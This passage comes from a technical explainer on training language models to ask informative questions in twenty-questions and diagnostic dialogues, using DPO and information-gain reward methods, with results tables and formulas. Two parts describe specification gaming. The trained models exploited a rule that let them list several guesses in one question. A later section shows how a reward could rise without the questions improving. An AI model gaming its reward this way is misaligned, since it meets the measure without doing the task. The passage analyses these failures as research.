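The researchers compared three versions of the model: the original, one trained with DPO on the pairs, and one trained to imitate complete dialogues containing only perfect questions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered the questions. None of the candidates in the five test sets had appeared in training. INLG used the same categories as the training games, with four items from each of two categories. Things and Celebrities used new categories, INLG 16 doubled the number of candidates from eight to 16, and BigBench mixed 16 concrete items, such as a frisbee, with 13 abstract ones, such as global poverty. The researchers did not test the imitation model on INLG 16 or BigBench.

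| Test set | Candidates | Version | Success (%) | Questions | Mean EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLG | 8 | Original | 56.7 | 7.1 | 0.34 |
| | | Imitation | 46.6 | 4.6 | 0.41 |
| | | DPO | 68.9 | 5.2 | 0.45 |
| Things | 8 | Original | 51.1 | 7.5 | 0.29 |
| | | Imitation | 42.2 | 5.4 | 0.31 |
| | | DPO | 61.1 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Celebrities | 8 | Original | 71.1 | 7.6 | 0.35 |
| | | Imitation | 46.7 | 5.5 | 0.39 |
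| | | DPO | 72.2 | 5.1 | 0.47 |
| INLG 16 | 16 | Original | 44.4 | 9.5 | 0.31 |
| | | DPO | 51.1 | 6.3 | 0.38 |
| BigBench | 29 | Original | 17.2 | 8.8 | 0.31 |
| | | DPO | 31.0 | 8.1 | 0.28 |

The columns for questions and EIG cover successful games only. On every set except BigBench, DPO shortened those games by two to three questions and raised EIG, and the researchers' significance tests support both changes. They report no significance test for the success rate, where the evidence is weaker. Each of the first four sets has 90 games, so the gain is 11 games on INLG and one on Celebrities. Over all five sets, success rose from 53% to 61%, which is probably a real but modest improvement.

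The task is also easier than these success rates suggest. With eight candidates and twenty questions, a player who asked about each candidate in turn ("Is it the elk? Is it the robin?") would win every game, after 4.5 questions on average and with a mean EIG of 0.67 bits. A player who always halved the candidates would need 3.5 questions on average. The DPO model won fewer games than the player who went through the list, took more questions on average and had a lower mean EIG. A model loses only if it goes twenty turns without naming the target, and a few lopsided questions aren't enough to cause that. It must have repeated itself or gone back to candidates that the answers had already excluded.

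### Why perfect dialogues taught less

The imitating model, trained only on ideal games, won fewer games than the original model, and its success on Celebrities dropped by 24 points. This is the most puzzling result, because on all three sets its questions were more informative than the original model's and its successful games were shorter.

Part of the explanation may be that the researchers kept the version from imitation training that asked the fewest questions per dialogue, so they would have passed over a version that won more games but took longer. Another possible cause is that the model had seen only perfect games, in which the number of candidates falls from eight to four to two. In real play, a questioner soon has seven or five candidates left, and the model had no examples of what to ask then.

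A later experiment suggests another cause. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model of similar size, to imitate a program that keeps an explicit belief and always asks the question with the highest EIG. They used three puzzles and two kinds of example. One kind contained only the program's questions and final decision. In the other, the program's belief was written out before each question, and the model learned to do the same.

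In the film puzzle, the model chooses ten pairs of films, asks a simulated user which film in each pair they prefer, and then recommends one of 40 other films. A model that had learned from questions alone picked the user's favourite in 8.5% of cases. With written beliefs, it did so in 34.5%, close to the program's 41%. To find the cause, Li and colleagues gave the questions-only model the program's questions, which hardly helped. Keeping the model's own questions but having an ideal calculation make the recommendation closed much of the gap. The model had collected much of the information it needed but could not work out what followed from it.

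The second puzzle is a word game with 40 possible words and feedback on each letter. The questions-only model usually had enough information to identify the word within three attempts, but then lost track and repeated old guesses. It needed 19.2 attempts on average, compared with 3.4 with written beliefs. In the third puzzle, the model must reconstruct hidden logic circuits, and the answers it receives make up most of the solution. Writing out the belief made almost no difference there (92.0% and 92.7%).

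The Llama 2 model may have failed in the same way, since it learned by imitation what good questions look like but not how to keep track of the remaining candidates. But the DPO model had no written beliefs either, and it improved. It also had 55,000 examples of questions to avoid, many of which the dialogue had already answered.

### Where the improvement came from

The researchers' analysis of individual turns fits this reading. In one INLG game, the candidates were four birds and four mammals (an elk, a fox, a hamster and a buffalo). Both the original model and the DPO model first asked whether the target was a bird, and the answer was "no". The original model then asked whether it was a mammal, although the answer had to be "yes". The DPO model instead asked about large hoofed animals, which separates the elk and the buffalo from the fox and the hamster.

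This was a general pattern. After a "no", the original model's next question on INLG had a mean EIG of 0.21 bits, and training raised that to 0.33. After a "yes", the mean rose only from 0.36 to 0.37. On INLG 16, the model improved after a "no" and got somewhat worse after a "yes". So most of what it learned was to use the information in a negative answer. When four candidates remain, confirmation questions like the one about mammals are the worse questions in the training pairs.

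About 60% of the DPO model's follow-up questions on INLG still had an EIG of zero. In ideal play the figure would be about 20%, because a player who is down to two candidates and guesses wrong still has to name the other. The high share of zero-EIG questions is the main reason the mean EIG stayed below 0.5, although training used a target of 1.

The higher mean EIG and the shorter games also largely reflect the same improvement. Identifying one of eight equally likely candidates takes 3 bits however many questions the player asks, so a shorter successful game tends to have a higher mean. On INLG, the original model's 7.1 questions at 0.34 bits each total 2.4 bits, and the DPO model's 5.2 questions at 0.45 bits each total 2.3. Both totals can fall short of 3 because some winning guesses are lucky.

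On BigBench, success rose while EIG fell from 0.31 to 0.28, which seems to break the pattern, but neither change is large enough to rule out chance. The set has only 29 games, of which the original model won five and the DPO model nine. Mean EIG is calculated only over won games, so the two means cover different games. For abstract targets, the original model's mean comes from a single win.

### More naming, fewer wasted questions

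Training also changed the kind of question the model asked. The share of hypothesis-testing questions rose from 47% to 60% on INLG and from 32% to 54% on Celebrities. It fell only on BigBench, and the drop was slight. Children who rely heavily on such questions are usually using a weak strategy, so the increase could look like a step backwards.

The counts suggest that naming takes up a larger share of the DPO model's questions because the model dropped many poor questions about features. Multiplying the shares by the length of the games gives about 3.4 naming questions and 3.7 questions about features per successful INLG game for the original model, compared with 3.1 and 2.1 for the DPO model. On Things, Celebrities and INLG 16, the number of naming questions also changed by less than half a question per game, while the number of questions about features fell by two and a half or more. The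 remaining questions about features were better, with a mean EIG of 0.62 bits on INLG instead of 0.42.

The pairs encourage the model to name a candidate when two are left, since a guess then yields a full bit of information. The prompt also encourages this, as it includes an instruction to guess once one or two candidates remain. Questions that name a candidate also became more informative, rising from 0.25 to 0.33 bits on INLG and from 0.15 to 0.36 bits on Celebrities, which suggests that the model guessed later or repeated fewer guesses.

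### Medical interviews

Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) tested a DPO-trained model outside the game, as the questioner in medical interviews, and found that the training improved success there too. They presented the work, *Boosting Questions' Effectiveness in Medical Interviews*, as a poster at a dialogue workshop in Trento that September.

*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* describes a newer experiment that used reinforcement learning instead of pairs, and it gives an idea of how large such a transfer can be. A small model, Gemma 4 E4B, practised twenty questions with diseases as targets. It then asked a simulated patient five open questions, and a separate model chose the diagnosis from the conversation. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 dermatology cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. These gains amount to four and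 five more correct diagnoses, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. Skill at one kind of inquiry also does not always carry over to another. When Li and colleagues trained their model on two of their puzzles and tested it on the third, it did no better than the untrained model.

Medical questions can also be ranked by criteria other than EIG. *Alfa* (2025) trains models on separate attributes of question quality, such as clarity, focus, medical accuracy and relevance to the diagnosis. It reports 56.6% fewer diagnostic errors and a win rate of 64.4% in comparisons of individual questions. A doctor's question can divide the possible diseases perfectly even if the patient cannot understand it. EIG does not account for this if the calculation assumes a reliable answer.

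### Limits of the 2024 method

The method depends on a closed list of candidates. The questioner sees all of them in advance, in both training and testing, so the model never has to think of the possibilities itself, as it would when asking about a stranger's tastes or an unexplained symptom. The researchers also gave all candidates equal probability, while acknowledging that the model has its own expectations about which are more likely. They allowed only "yes" and "no" as answers, which leaves the annotator with no good reply to a question such as "Is it living?" when the candidate is a dinosaur.

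Such errors matter more than their frequency suggests, because the procedure keeps sampling until the annotator's labels split evenly and will accept an uneven question if a wrong label makes the split look even. The researchers inspected the dialogues and considered the labels accurate overall.

The experiments covered one model, the 7B version of Llama 2, and one training algorithm. Larger versions did not fit on the available hardware without compression, which lowered success in preliminary trials. The 7B model, released in 2023, had much room to improve at tracking a short list, so a stronger model that rarely asks whether an animal is a mammal after learning that it isn't a bird would gain less from these pairs.

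The dataset was fixed before training began. Every rejected question came from the original model, in a game that had gone perfectly up to that point. The pairs become less useful as the model stops making those mistakes, and they don't cover the situations that the trained model's own imperfect questions lead to. Reinforcement learning can avoid this by scoring questions from new dialogues that the model produces as it learns.

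## How does information gain work as a reward in reinforcement learning?

The simplest reward for a game of twenty questions is a single number at the end, such as 1 if the model names the target and 0 if it doesn't. This outcome reward carries little information about individual questions. Suppose a model asks several good questions about the eight animals, then asks whether the target is an animal, and goes on to win. Standard GRPO gives the same credit to every word the model wrote in that game, so the pointless question becomes more likely along with the good ones. After a lost game, the good questions become less likely along with the bad ones. These errors tend to cancel out over many games, because good questions are more common in games the model wins, but one number is a very noisy measure of up to twenty choices. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

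A pure outcome reward is less useful when targets are hard. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, and there are none if every attempt fails. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) had a four-billion-parameter model play eight games for each of 433 secret words. Before reinforcement learning, the model lost all eight games for 63% of the words. With a pure outcome reward, it would learn nothing from those games, even if it asked better questions in some than in others.

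One established remedy is a critic, a second network that learns to predict at each turn how the game will end. A question earns credit if it improves the prediction. Auzina and colleagues consider critics often too computationally demanding for large language models. Information gain can replace the critic because it scores each question individually. ASIG, which Hartmann and colleagues presented in July 2026, uses EIG, so a question's score does not depend on which target the answerer has in mind. ΔBelief-RL, which Auzina and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a belief-change reward, which gives a question credit if the model assigns the true target a higher probability after the answer than before.

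### Adding EIG to an outcome reward

ASIG stands for "amortised sequential information gathering". Hartmann and colleagues trained the 7B and 14B versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and used the 72B version as the answerer. The model first plays complete games, and training then starts from the dialogue up to some turn in the middle of a game. From there the model writes eight continuations of three questions each, and the answerer replies to every question. All eight share the same history and target, so their scores differ only because of what happens after that point.

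The reward for a continuation that starts at turn t is:

R = α · EIG(qₜ) + β · (rₜ + 0.9 rₜ₊₁ + 0.81 rₜ₊₂) / 2.71

EIG(qₜ) is the estimated expected information gain of the first question, in bits. Each r is the outcome reward for one turn, which is +5 for naming the target and −1 for any other question. The factors 0.9 and 0.81 make a later success count for less, and dividing by 2.71 (the sum of 1, 0.9 and 0.81) turns the outcome part into a weighted average. The weight β is always 1, while α changes during training. The program estimates EIG with BED-LLM's procedure, using 15 candidates that the model in training generates and assesses itself.

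If a finished game earns nothing further, the outcome part of the reward is 1.85 for naming the target on the first question, 1.29 on the second, 0.79 on the third, and −1 for not naming it. EIG can add at most 1. Early in a game, the model will rarely find the target within three questions, so all eight continuations usually have the same outcome score and EIG alone determines which first question GRPO favours. Near the end, a correct guess outweighs any difference in EIG.

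The outcome part of the reward can also favour informative questions. With the eight animals, naming three of them in a row earns −0.13 on average. Asking about mammals first and then naming two of the four remaining animals earns 0.02. Over three turns, the mammal question therefore has a small advantage even before EIG is added.

In preliminary runs, the model rarely named a specific target, and a model that asks only about features can earn a high EIG without ever winning. Hartmann and colleagues therefore set α to 0 for the first 20 of 40 training rounds, so that only the outcome counted, and to 1 for the rest. This curriculum increased the share of hypothesis-testing questions.

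The 1,000 training targets came from 20 categories, including fruit, cities and rivers. The tests used two other categories, with 100 targets in each. This table gives the percentage of targets that each method named within twenty turns, averaged over five rounds:

| Model | Test category | Base model | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Animals | 7.6 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plants | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.8 |
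| Qwen2.5-14B | Animals | 35.0 | 39.2 | 26.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Plants | 11.8 | 13.6 | 21.0 |

Training more than doubled the 7B model's success rate. For the 14B model the gains were 4.2 and 1.8 points, hardly more than the variation between rounds. ASIG did better than BED-LLM on animals and worse on plants, though the difference for the 7B model on animals is well within the noise. ASIG had a clearer advantage in speed, taking as long per game as the base model, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. Training did not harm the models' general abilities, as their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by at most 0.2 points. On medical interviews, which neither model had trained on, the 7B model improved slightly and the 14B model's results were mixed.

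Much of the 7B model's improvement may come from guessing earlier. After training, it named candidates more often than the base model throughout the game, while the 14B model's share of such questions barely changed. In one game where the target was a fir, the base model asked about spines, smell and variegated leaves, named only two trees (on turns 18 and 20), and lost. The trained model found out that the plant was a conifer, tried pine, cedar and spruce, and won on turn 16. A model could learn to guess earlier from the outcome reward alone.

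Hartmann and colleagues did not train one version with only EIG and another with only the outcome reward, so their results do not show how much each contributed. They leave this to future work. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* partly addresses the question by retraining ASIG without the outcome reward, using Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The retrained model did no better than the base model when neither reasoned in writing before asking, but written reasoning improved it substantially. The outcome reward may therefore have been essential to ASIG's original gains, although the change of model allows other explanations.

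Evidence from imitation suggests that EIG can nevertheless be a useful training signal. Li and colleagues trained models to imitate two versions of a program with an explicit belief, one that chose its questions using EIG and one that chose them at random. The models that imitated the EIG version consistently did better.

### Rewarding a rise in belief

The belief-change reward needs neither a belief set nor answer probabilities for other candidates. After each answer, the program adds the words "Is the secret" to the dialogue and reads off the probability that the model would continue with the actual target. Call this probability bₜ. The reward for turn t is:

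rₜ = outcome + λ · max(log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁, 0) + penalties

A win adds 2 to every turn of the game. The penalties are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for repeating a question and 5 for an invalid one. Because of the logarithm, raising the belief in the target from 0.1% to 1% earns as much as raising it from 10% to 100%, so an early question can earn a reward while the target is still very unlikely. The reward also takes the maximum with zero, which researchers call clipping, so a fall in belief brings no penalty. This changes the incentives as well as the size of the reward. The program has to know the target, which is easy in training because it chose the target.

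GRPO then compares each turn with the same turn in 15 other games about the same target. This gives more detailed feedback than one score per game, but unlike in ASIG, the games being compared don't share a history. A mediocre question on turn six can score well because the first five were so good that almost any answer would raise the probability of the target.

Auzina and colleagues first checked whether the small models' beliefs were good enough to serve as a reward. They took games played by another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and measured how the small models' beliefs changed from turn to turn. The probability they assigned to the true target rose on average, and it rose faster in games that DeepSeek won. In a second test, a program generated eight questions at each turn, obtained the answer to each, and kept the question that raised this probability most. This increased success with all three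 models tested. The method can't be used in actual play, since choosing the question requires knowing the target, but it shows that questions with a large belief change tend to help.

They then trained the 1.7B and 4B versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's successor to Qwen2.5. The secret words were common English nouns, and the questioner received no category or list. Both models first imitated 8,918 example turns from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. That imitation stage is the starting point in this table. The outcome-reward version uses StarPO, an existing method.

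| Model | Training | Success (%) | Words guessed at least once in eight games (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Imitation only | 10.0 | 32.0 |
| | + outcome reward | 16.5 | 45.7 |
| | + belief-change reward | 24.8 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation only | 13.3 | 36.9 |
| | + outcome reward | 24.4 | 59.1 |
| | + belief-change reward | 33.7 | 64.0 |

The "belief-change" rows also include the outcome reward, so the comparison shows that the extra score adds 8.3 points for the smaller model and 9.4 for the larger. (An appendix gives 35.7% instead of 33.7% for the 4B model.) The new reward also reduced repeated questions faster during training and shortened the games, although StarPO penalised long games too. The 4B model's success rate was 31.2% and 37.6% with two other, much larger models as answerers, so it had not just adapted to one answerer.

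Both trained models had a higher success rate than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters and won 14.4% of its games. The rules make this comparison less impressive because they allowed several guesses at once. Any question that contained the secret word won the game, and the trained models learned to list examples when asking about a category. In one game the 4B model won by asking whether the fruit was "a honeycrisp apple, or a McIntosh apple, or a cider apple". The comparison between the two rewards is fairer because the outcome-reward models had also trained under these rules, while DeepSeek had not.

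### Weight and clipping

The belief-change reward has no upper limit, and its scale affects whether training is stable. The raw change in log-probability ranged from about −22 to 24. With a weight of λ = 0.1, which gave the best results, a single answer could add up to 2.4 to the reward, more than the 2 given for winning. Training was also stable at 0.05, but it collapsed at 0.5 and above, where an exceptional answer could receive six times the reward for winning.

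Auzina and colleagues compared five ways of processing the change before weighting it. Clipping at zero worked best, and a variant that also rescaled the positive values came close. Leaving the change as it was and measuring beliefs with a slowly updated copy of the model both did markedly worse, because large negative values could overwhelm the outcome reward. Squeezing the change into a fixed range with a smooth curve failed because it made large and moderate gains look too similar. Among the penalties, the small one applied at every turn affected training the most.

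### Longer games and other tasks

Training games ended after 20 turns. At that limit, the 4B model trained with the belief-change reward had a success rate 9 points higher than the one trained with only the outcome reward. When the limit was raised to 50 turns, the gap grew to 26 points.

The researchers also tested the models on tasks that were not in their training. In city guessing, the model must identify a person's home city from answers that can be full sentences. In the murder mysteries, it investigates a crime with at most five suspects, and in customer service, it must find the cause of a fault from a vague complaint. The table shows the lead over the model trained with only the outcome reward, in percentage points for a single attempt.

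| Task | Number of cases | Lead, 1.7B | Lead, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| City guessing | 185 | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder mysteries | 50 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 200 | 5.1 | 11.1 |

City guessing is the most useful check on the twenty-questions results because the researchers disallowed questions that named several cities, and the 4B model still kept its lead. When the target was Ujjain, an Indian pilgrimage city, the model asked whether the city was a religious centre and found it in nine questions. The outcome-reward model went through Indian states one by one and needed 16. The murder mysteries show the largest leads, but they are a weaker test because they have only 50 cases, few suspects and no similar ban on questions.

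One simulated customer complained that their car shook when it stood still. The model trained with the belief-change reward asked about the engine, oil and fuel system, and identified a worn engine mount on its tenth question. The outcome-reward model used most of its 20 turns to ask about the make of the car, partly because the customer kept switching between a Honda and a Toyota. But the make was of little use for finding the fault, and the imitation-only model solved the same case in 16 turns.

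In the fourth task, personalization, the model had a three-turn conversation with a simulated user before giving advice, for example about a budget, and another model rated the advice from 1 to 10. The belief-change reward raised the ratings by up to 15% over the other versions. This effect is smaller, and it is harder to interpret because advice can be good for reasons unrelated to the questions.

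### When belief change and EIG agree

EIG averages over all candidates, while the belief-change reward depends on one target and one answer. The average belief change equals EIG if the questioner updates its belief by the rules of probability and each target occurs as often as the belief implies.

When the answer a arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a target t by P(a | t, q) / P(a | q). The change in the logarithm of that probability is therefore the logarithm of this ratio. Averaging over all targets and answers gives:

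Σₜ P(t) Σₐ P(a | t, q) log₂ [P(a | t, q) / P(a | q)] = H(A | q) − Σₜ P(t) H(A | t, q)

The right-hand side is the answer-side form of EIG. The proof applies to the unclipped change. If the probability of the true target sometimes falls, clipping removes those decreases, so the average is higher than EIG.

Suppose there are eight equally likely animals, four of them mammals. "Is it a mammal?" always earns 1 bit, because either answer doubles the probability of the target. "Is it a cat?" earns 3 bits if the answer is yes but only 0.19 if it is no, because ruling out the cat raises the target's probability only from one in eight to one in seven. The average, 0.54 bits, is the question's EIG. But in the one game in eight where the target is a cat, the cat question earns three times as much as the mammal question, despite its lower EIG. The belief-change reward therefore depends partly on luck,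 unlike EIG.

In GRPO this luck affects a whole group, because all attempts in the group share a target. If the target is a cat, every attempt that names the cat beats every attempt that asks about mammals, so training wrongly favors the guess. Training on the other seven targets corrects this over time. ΔBelief-RL also divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, which limits the effect of a lucky guess. If half the attempts in a group ask each question, a lucky guess then shifts training toward guessing no more than an ordinary miss shifts it away.

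The belief change can also differ from the information gain of an answer, even though their averages are equal. In the earlier example, where the questioner is 90% sure of the cat, the information gain after a "no" is negative. But if the target is a duck, the same "no" raises the probability of a duck from 1.4% to 14.3%, a belief change of 3.32 bits. A "yes" gives only 0.15 bits, and the average is again the EIG, 0.47 bits. The belief-change reward can therefore be positive for an answer that leaves the questioner more uncertain, because it measures how much the probability of the true target rises.

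The second condition often fails in practice. If the training targets are always mammals but the questioner's belief covers all eight animals, "Is it a cat?" is right one time in four and earns 0.90 bits on average instead of 0.54, while "Is it a bird?" earns 0.42 instead of 0.81. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* gives the general formula, in which the average belief change equals the EIG for someone who knows how often each training target occurs, plus a term for how much that person's predictions of the answer differ from the questioner's. EIG computed from the questioner's belief does not depend on which targets the training games use.

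The same paper compares the two rewards. Its method, AR-BED, trains a model to reason in writing before it asks a question. The researchers trained two versions of Gemma 4 E4B on the same positions from animal games, with the same list of 200 candidates. One version received the EIG of its question as its reward, and the other received the belief change for the game's actual target. Neither received an outcome reward.

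| Measure | EIG reward | Belief-change reward |
|---|---|---|
| Success, animals (%) | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| EIG per question, animals (bits) | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Success, celebrities (%) | 17.3 | 23.3 |

The EIG reward also gave better results on plants and countries, which, like celebrities, were absent from training. This fits the argument about luck, but the evidence is modest. Each success rate comes from 150 games, so a nine-point gap could be due to chance, as could the reversal on celebrities. Each reward was also used in only one training run. The games used only 100 of the 200 animals as targets, so the two rewards may have differed in their averages as well as in their noise. The researchers do not attribute the whole difference to noise.

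The comparison does not settle which of the two earlier methods is better, because AR-BED computed its belief-change reward from a fixed list with exact updates, whereas ΔBelief-RL uses the model's own probability for a word and has no list. EIG can be used only where a program can construct plausible candidates and predict their answers, but a belief-change reward works for any task with a known correct result.

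### Rewarding what a question makes possible

Both rewards measure a question's value only one turn ahead. The AR-BED paper shows what this can miss with an artificial example of 32 diseases and 25 tests. In any case, only eight of the tests reveal anything about the disease, and a hidden setting determines which eight. The 25th test reveals the setting but nothing about the disease, so its EIG is zero, even though it makes later tests far more useful.

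They trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two versions of the reward. The first counted only the EIG of the current test, and the second added 0.9 times the EIG of the next one. The model trained with the first version tended to choose a test that was immediately informative, and it could identify 30.2% of the diseases after five tests. The model trained with the second version learned to check the setting first and reached 75.0%. It was slightly behind after one test (3.1% against 5.2%) but ahead after three.

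Looking ahead helps less in ordinary games of twenty questions. Training AR-BED with two- or three-step rewards raised the average EIG by less than 0.02 bits per question. In a simulation in which GPT-5 asked the questions, choosing the first question for its effect over three turns left 18.0 of 200 candidates after those turns, compared with 20.3 when it was chosen for its immediate EIG. These results support the common practice of looking only one turn ahead, at least in this game.

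In open conversation, a question may have more effect on what follows. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) combines two scores for each question. The first counts the new pieces of needed information in the answer, up to a cap that keeps one very productive question from dominating training. The second is the average final result of several simulated continuations of the conversation. A question that brings nothing new still receives that average, minus a penalty for the wasted turn. The simulations replace a critic, which would require a second network, but the program must generate the rest of the conversation for each one.

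### Whose beliefs determine the reward?

ASIG and ΔBelief-RL both compute the reward from the probabilities of the model being trained. The same question can earn a different reward as the model changes, even if the dialogue and the target are the same. This is also true of IGPO, an earlier method that Guoqing Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for models that search for information. IGPO rewards each turn for the rise in the model's probability of the correct answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) builds on IGPO for models that use software tools. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, identifies the need for a reliable probability estimate at every turn as IGPO's main limitation.

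A frozen copy of the model keeps the standard constant because training does not alter it. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) uses a frozen copy in CIGAsk, a method for answering ambiguous questions about financial tables and other texts. The reward compares the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply to the model's question. Li, Wu and Meng trained Qwen2.5-7B and scored its final answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with the correct answers.

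| Source of the belief-change reward | Overlap, all cases | Overlap after a question |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | 0.795 | 0.768 |
| No such reward | 0.744 | 0.700 |
| Model in training | 0.607 | 0.359 |

All three versions kept the outcome reward and a bonus for asking only when the request was ambiguous. The belief-change reward improved the answers moderately when it was computed with the frozen copy, but made them worse than leaving it out when it was computed with the changing model. Each row comes from a single training run, but the drop from 0.744 to 0.607 is large. *CIGPO* (2026) also uses a frozen model to reward each step, for models that read through documents to find evidence.

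ΔBelief-RL still improved with beliefs from the changing model. This may be because its belief-change reward had a small weight, because of the clipping, or because the probability of one secret word is more stable than that of a longer answer. ΔBelief-RL also tested a slowly updated copy of the model, but the poor result doesn't settle the matter because it may be due to the missing clipping.

AR-BED separates the beliefs from the model entirely. It uses a fixed list of candidates, and GPT-5, a much stronger model, estimates the probability of "yes", "no" and "maybe" for each question and candidate. The program can store and reuse these estimates, so a training step took 47 seconds, compared with 136 for ASIG. AR-BED also won more games than BED-LLM and the EIG-only version of ASIG in most categories, and it played a game in 39 seconds, while BED-LLM needed about 40 minutes. GPT-5's knowledge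 and the training in written reasoning probably both contributed to the higher success rate, but the comparison does not separate their effects.

A fixed list has its own weakness, since it determines which questions count as informative. The researchers trained one version with 100 varied animals and another with 100 mammals, and gave both the category "animals" in the test games. In the second version's training, "Is it a mammal?" received almost no reward because every candidate was a mammal. The mammal-trained version had a success rate of 16.7%, compared with 41.3% for the version trained with varied animals, and it did worse even when the target was a mammal.

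## Can the reward rise without the questions getting better?

Rewarding information gain makes sense only if high-scoring questions help the questioner find the target. Two studies have measured how closely the score and success go together. Neither used the score for training, so they cannot show what happens when a model is trained to raise it.

### Does information gain go with success?

In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had models identify each of 858 everyday objects by asking up to 50 questions of any form. The models had no list of candidate objects, so the researchers measured information gain over concepts instead. After each answer, a separate model named up to five concepts, such as "metal", and scored how strongly the answer supported each. A program turned these scores into a probability distribution and measured how much it had changed since the previous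 turn.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the questioner, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with 43% shorter games. The rank correlation between a game's average gain and its length was −0.63. The correlation was stronger, at −0.90 and −0.95, in 160 games played by four people, two of whom helped write the paper.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers tried 21 combinations of values for the measure's two settings on 40 games and kept the one with the strongest negative correlation. In nine of the 21, higher gain correlated with longer games. In addition, the p-value they report for the −0.63 correlation fits a sample of about 110 games, far fewer than 858.

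The formula itself inflates the score for new concepts, because it assigns a probability of one in a trillion to any concept that has not come up before. If "metal" then receives a fifth of the total belief, it alone adds 7.5 bits, more than it takes to single out one of a hundred objects. The measure therefore largely counts new topics, and a model trained on it could earn a high reward by collecting new facts whether or not they narrowed down the object.

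Changing the questions gives more direct evidence than correlation does. When a rule stopped Llama from asking the same type of question twice in a row, its success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%. When it could only ask open questions or make guesses, the rate reached 97.4%. Both rules favour questions that score well on the measure. But the second also makes the game easier, because "What is it made of?" gets a fuller answer than "Is it metal?"

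Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, used a simpler measure. The questioner had up to 30 yes-or-no questions to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities. After each answer, another model removed the cities that no longer fitted, and the gain was the fall in the entropy of the remaining list. No game could yield more than log₂ 40, or 5.32 bits. Each row of this table covers 120 games.

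| Questioner | Sees the list | Reasons in writing | Games won (%) | Gain per question (bits) | Total gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | yes | 94 | 0.41 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | no | no | 8 | 0.17 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | no | 77 | 0.42 | 4.80 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | yes | 93 | 0.42 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-30B | no | no | 10 | 0.14 | 3.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | no | 81 | 0.35 | 5.21 |
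| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on language games | no | no | 78 | 0.40 | 5.14 |

Gain per question correlates fairly well with success, partly because a model that never finds the city spreads its gain over 30 questions. Total gain does not correlate well with success. Without written reasoning or a list, Qwen3-8B had a total gain of 4.95 bits, which leaves about as much uncertainty as 1.3 equally likely cities, but it won only 8% of its games. When it could see the list, its total gain was slightly lower and it won 77%.

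One reason is that the score is calculated over a list of 40 cities, while a questioner without the list has thousands to consider. Another may be the prompt's instruction to "avoid questions that reveal the specific target", which a model could easily interpret as a ban on guessing.

The last two rows come closest to a test of training. The trained version of Llama had a higher gain per question than the original but won slightly fewer games. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Llama was trained with a reward for outcomes rather than information gain.

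### A limit on the total

One might expect a model to inflate its reward simply by asking more questions. With a fixed belief that the questioner updates by the rules of probability, this is impossible. The entropy left after one answer is the entropy with which the next question starts, so when the EIGs of a whole dialogue are added up, the intermediate terms cancel. On average over targets and answers:

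E[EIG₁ + EIG₂ + … + EIGₙ] = H(T) − E[H(T | all n answers)] ≤ H(T)

This is the chain rule for information. For the eight animals the limit is 3 bits, whether the questioner asks three questions or fifty.

The limit applies to the average, and a single dialogue can exceed it. Suppose the questioner names the animals one by one. If the target is the first, the only question has an EIG of 0.54 bits. If the first seven guesses all miss, their EIGs add up to 5.24 bits, because each guess has a higher EIG as the list gets shorter. The average total over all eight targets is exactly 3 bits.

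Halving the list also yields 3 bits, in three questions. A reward for total EIG would therefore be the same for the best strategy and one of the slowest, as long as both had time to finish. A turn limit breaks the tie, because naming animals yields only 1.55 bits on average after three questions.

### A higher score for a worse opening

Scoring each question separately favours speed, but it can let the reward rise while the dialogue gets worse, even if every EIG is exact. Suppose the questioner may ask two of these three questions about the eight animals: "Is it a mammal?", "Is it a bird?" and "Does it have webbed feet?" Only the duck and the frog have webbed feet. The first question has an EIG of 1 bit, and the other two have 0.81 bits each. The table shows the best second question after each answer.

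| First question | Second, after "yes" | Second, after "no" | Total EIG (bits) | Chance of then naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal? (1 bit) | neither helps | Bird? (1 bit) | 1.5 | 3 in 8 |
| Bird? (0.81 bits) | Webbed feet? (1 bit) | Mammal? (0.92 bits) | 1.75 | 4 in 8 |

The mammal question has the highest EIG, but after a "yes" the questioner has no way to tell the four mammals apart. A reward for immediate EIG would train a model to ask this question first instead of the one about birds. The model's reward for its first question would rise from 0.81 to 1 bit, while its chance of success would fall from one half to three eighths.

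The difference disappears if the questioner can ask all three questions. It also shrinks if the questioner can think of others, such as "Is it a pet?" This may be why looking ahead helped so little when AR-BED played ordinary games of twenty questions.

Hartmann and colleagues call methods that calculate EIG during the game "typically myopic", or short-sighted. The EIG part of their own reward in ASIG is also short-sighted, but the outcome part extends two questions further and can correct some short-sighted choices.

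### When the model supplies its own beliefs

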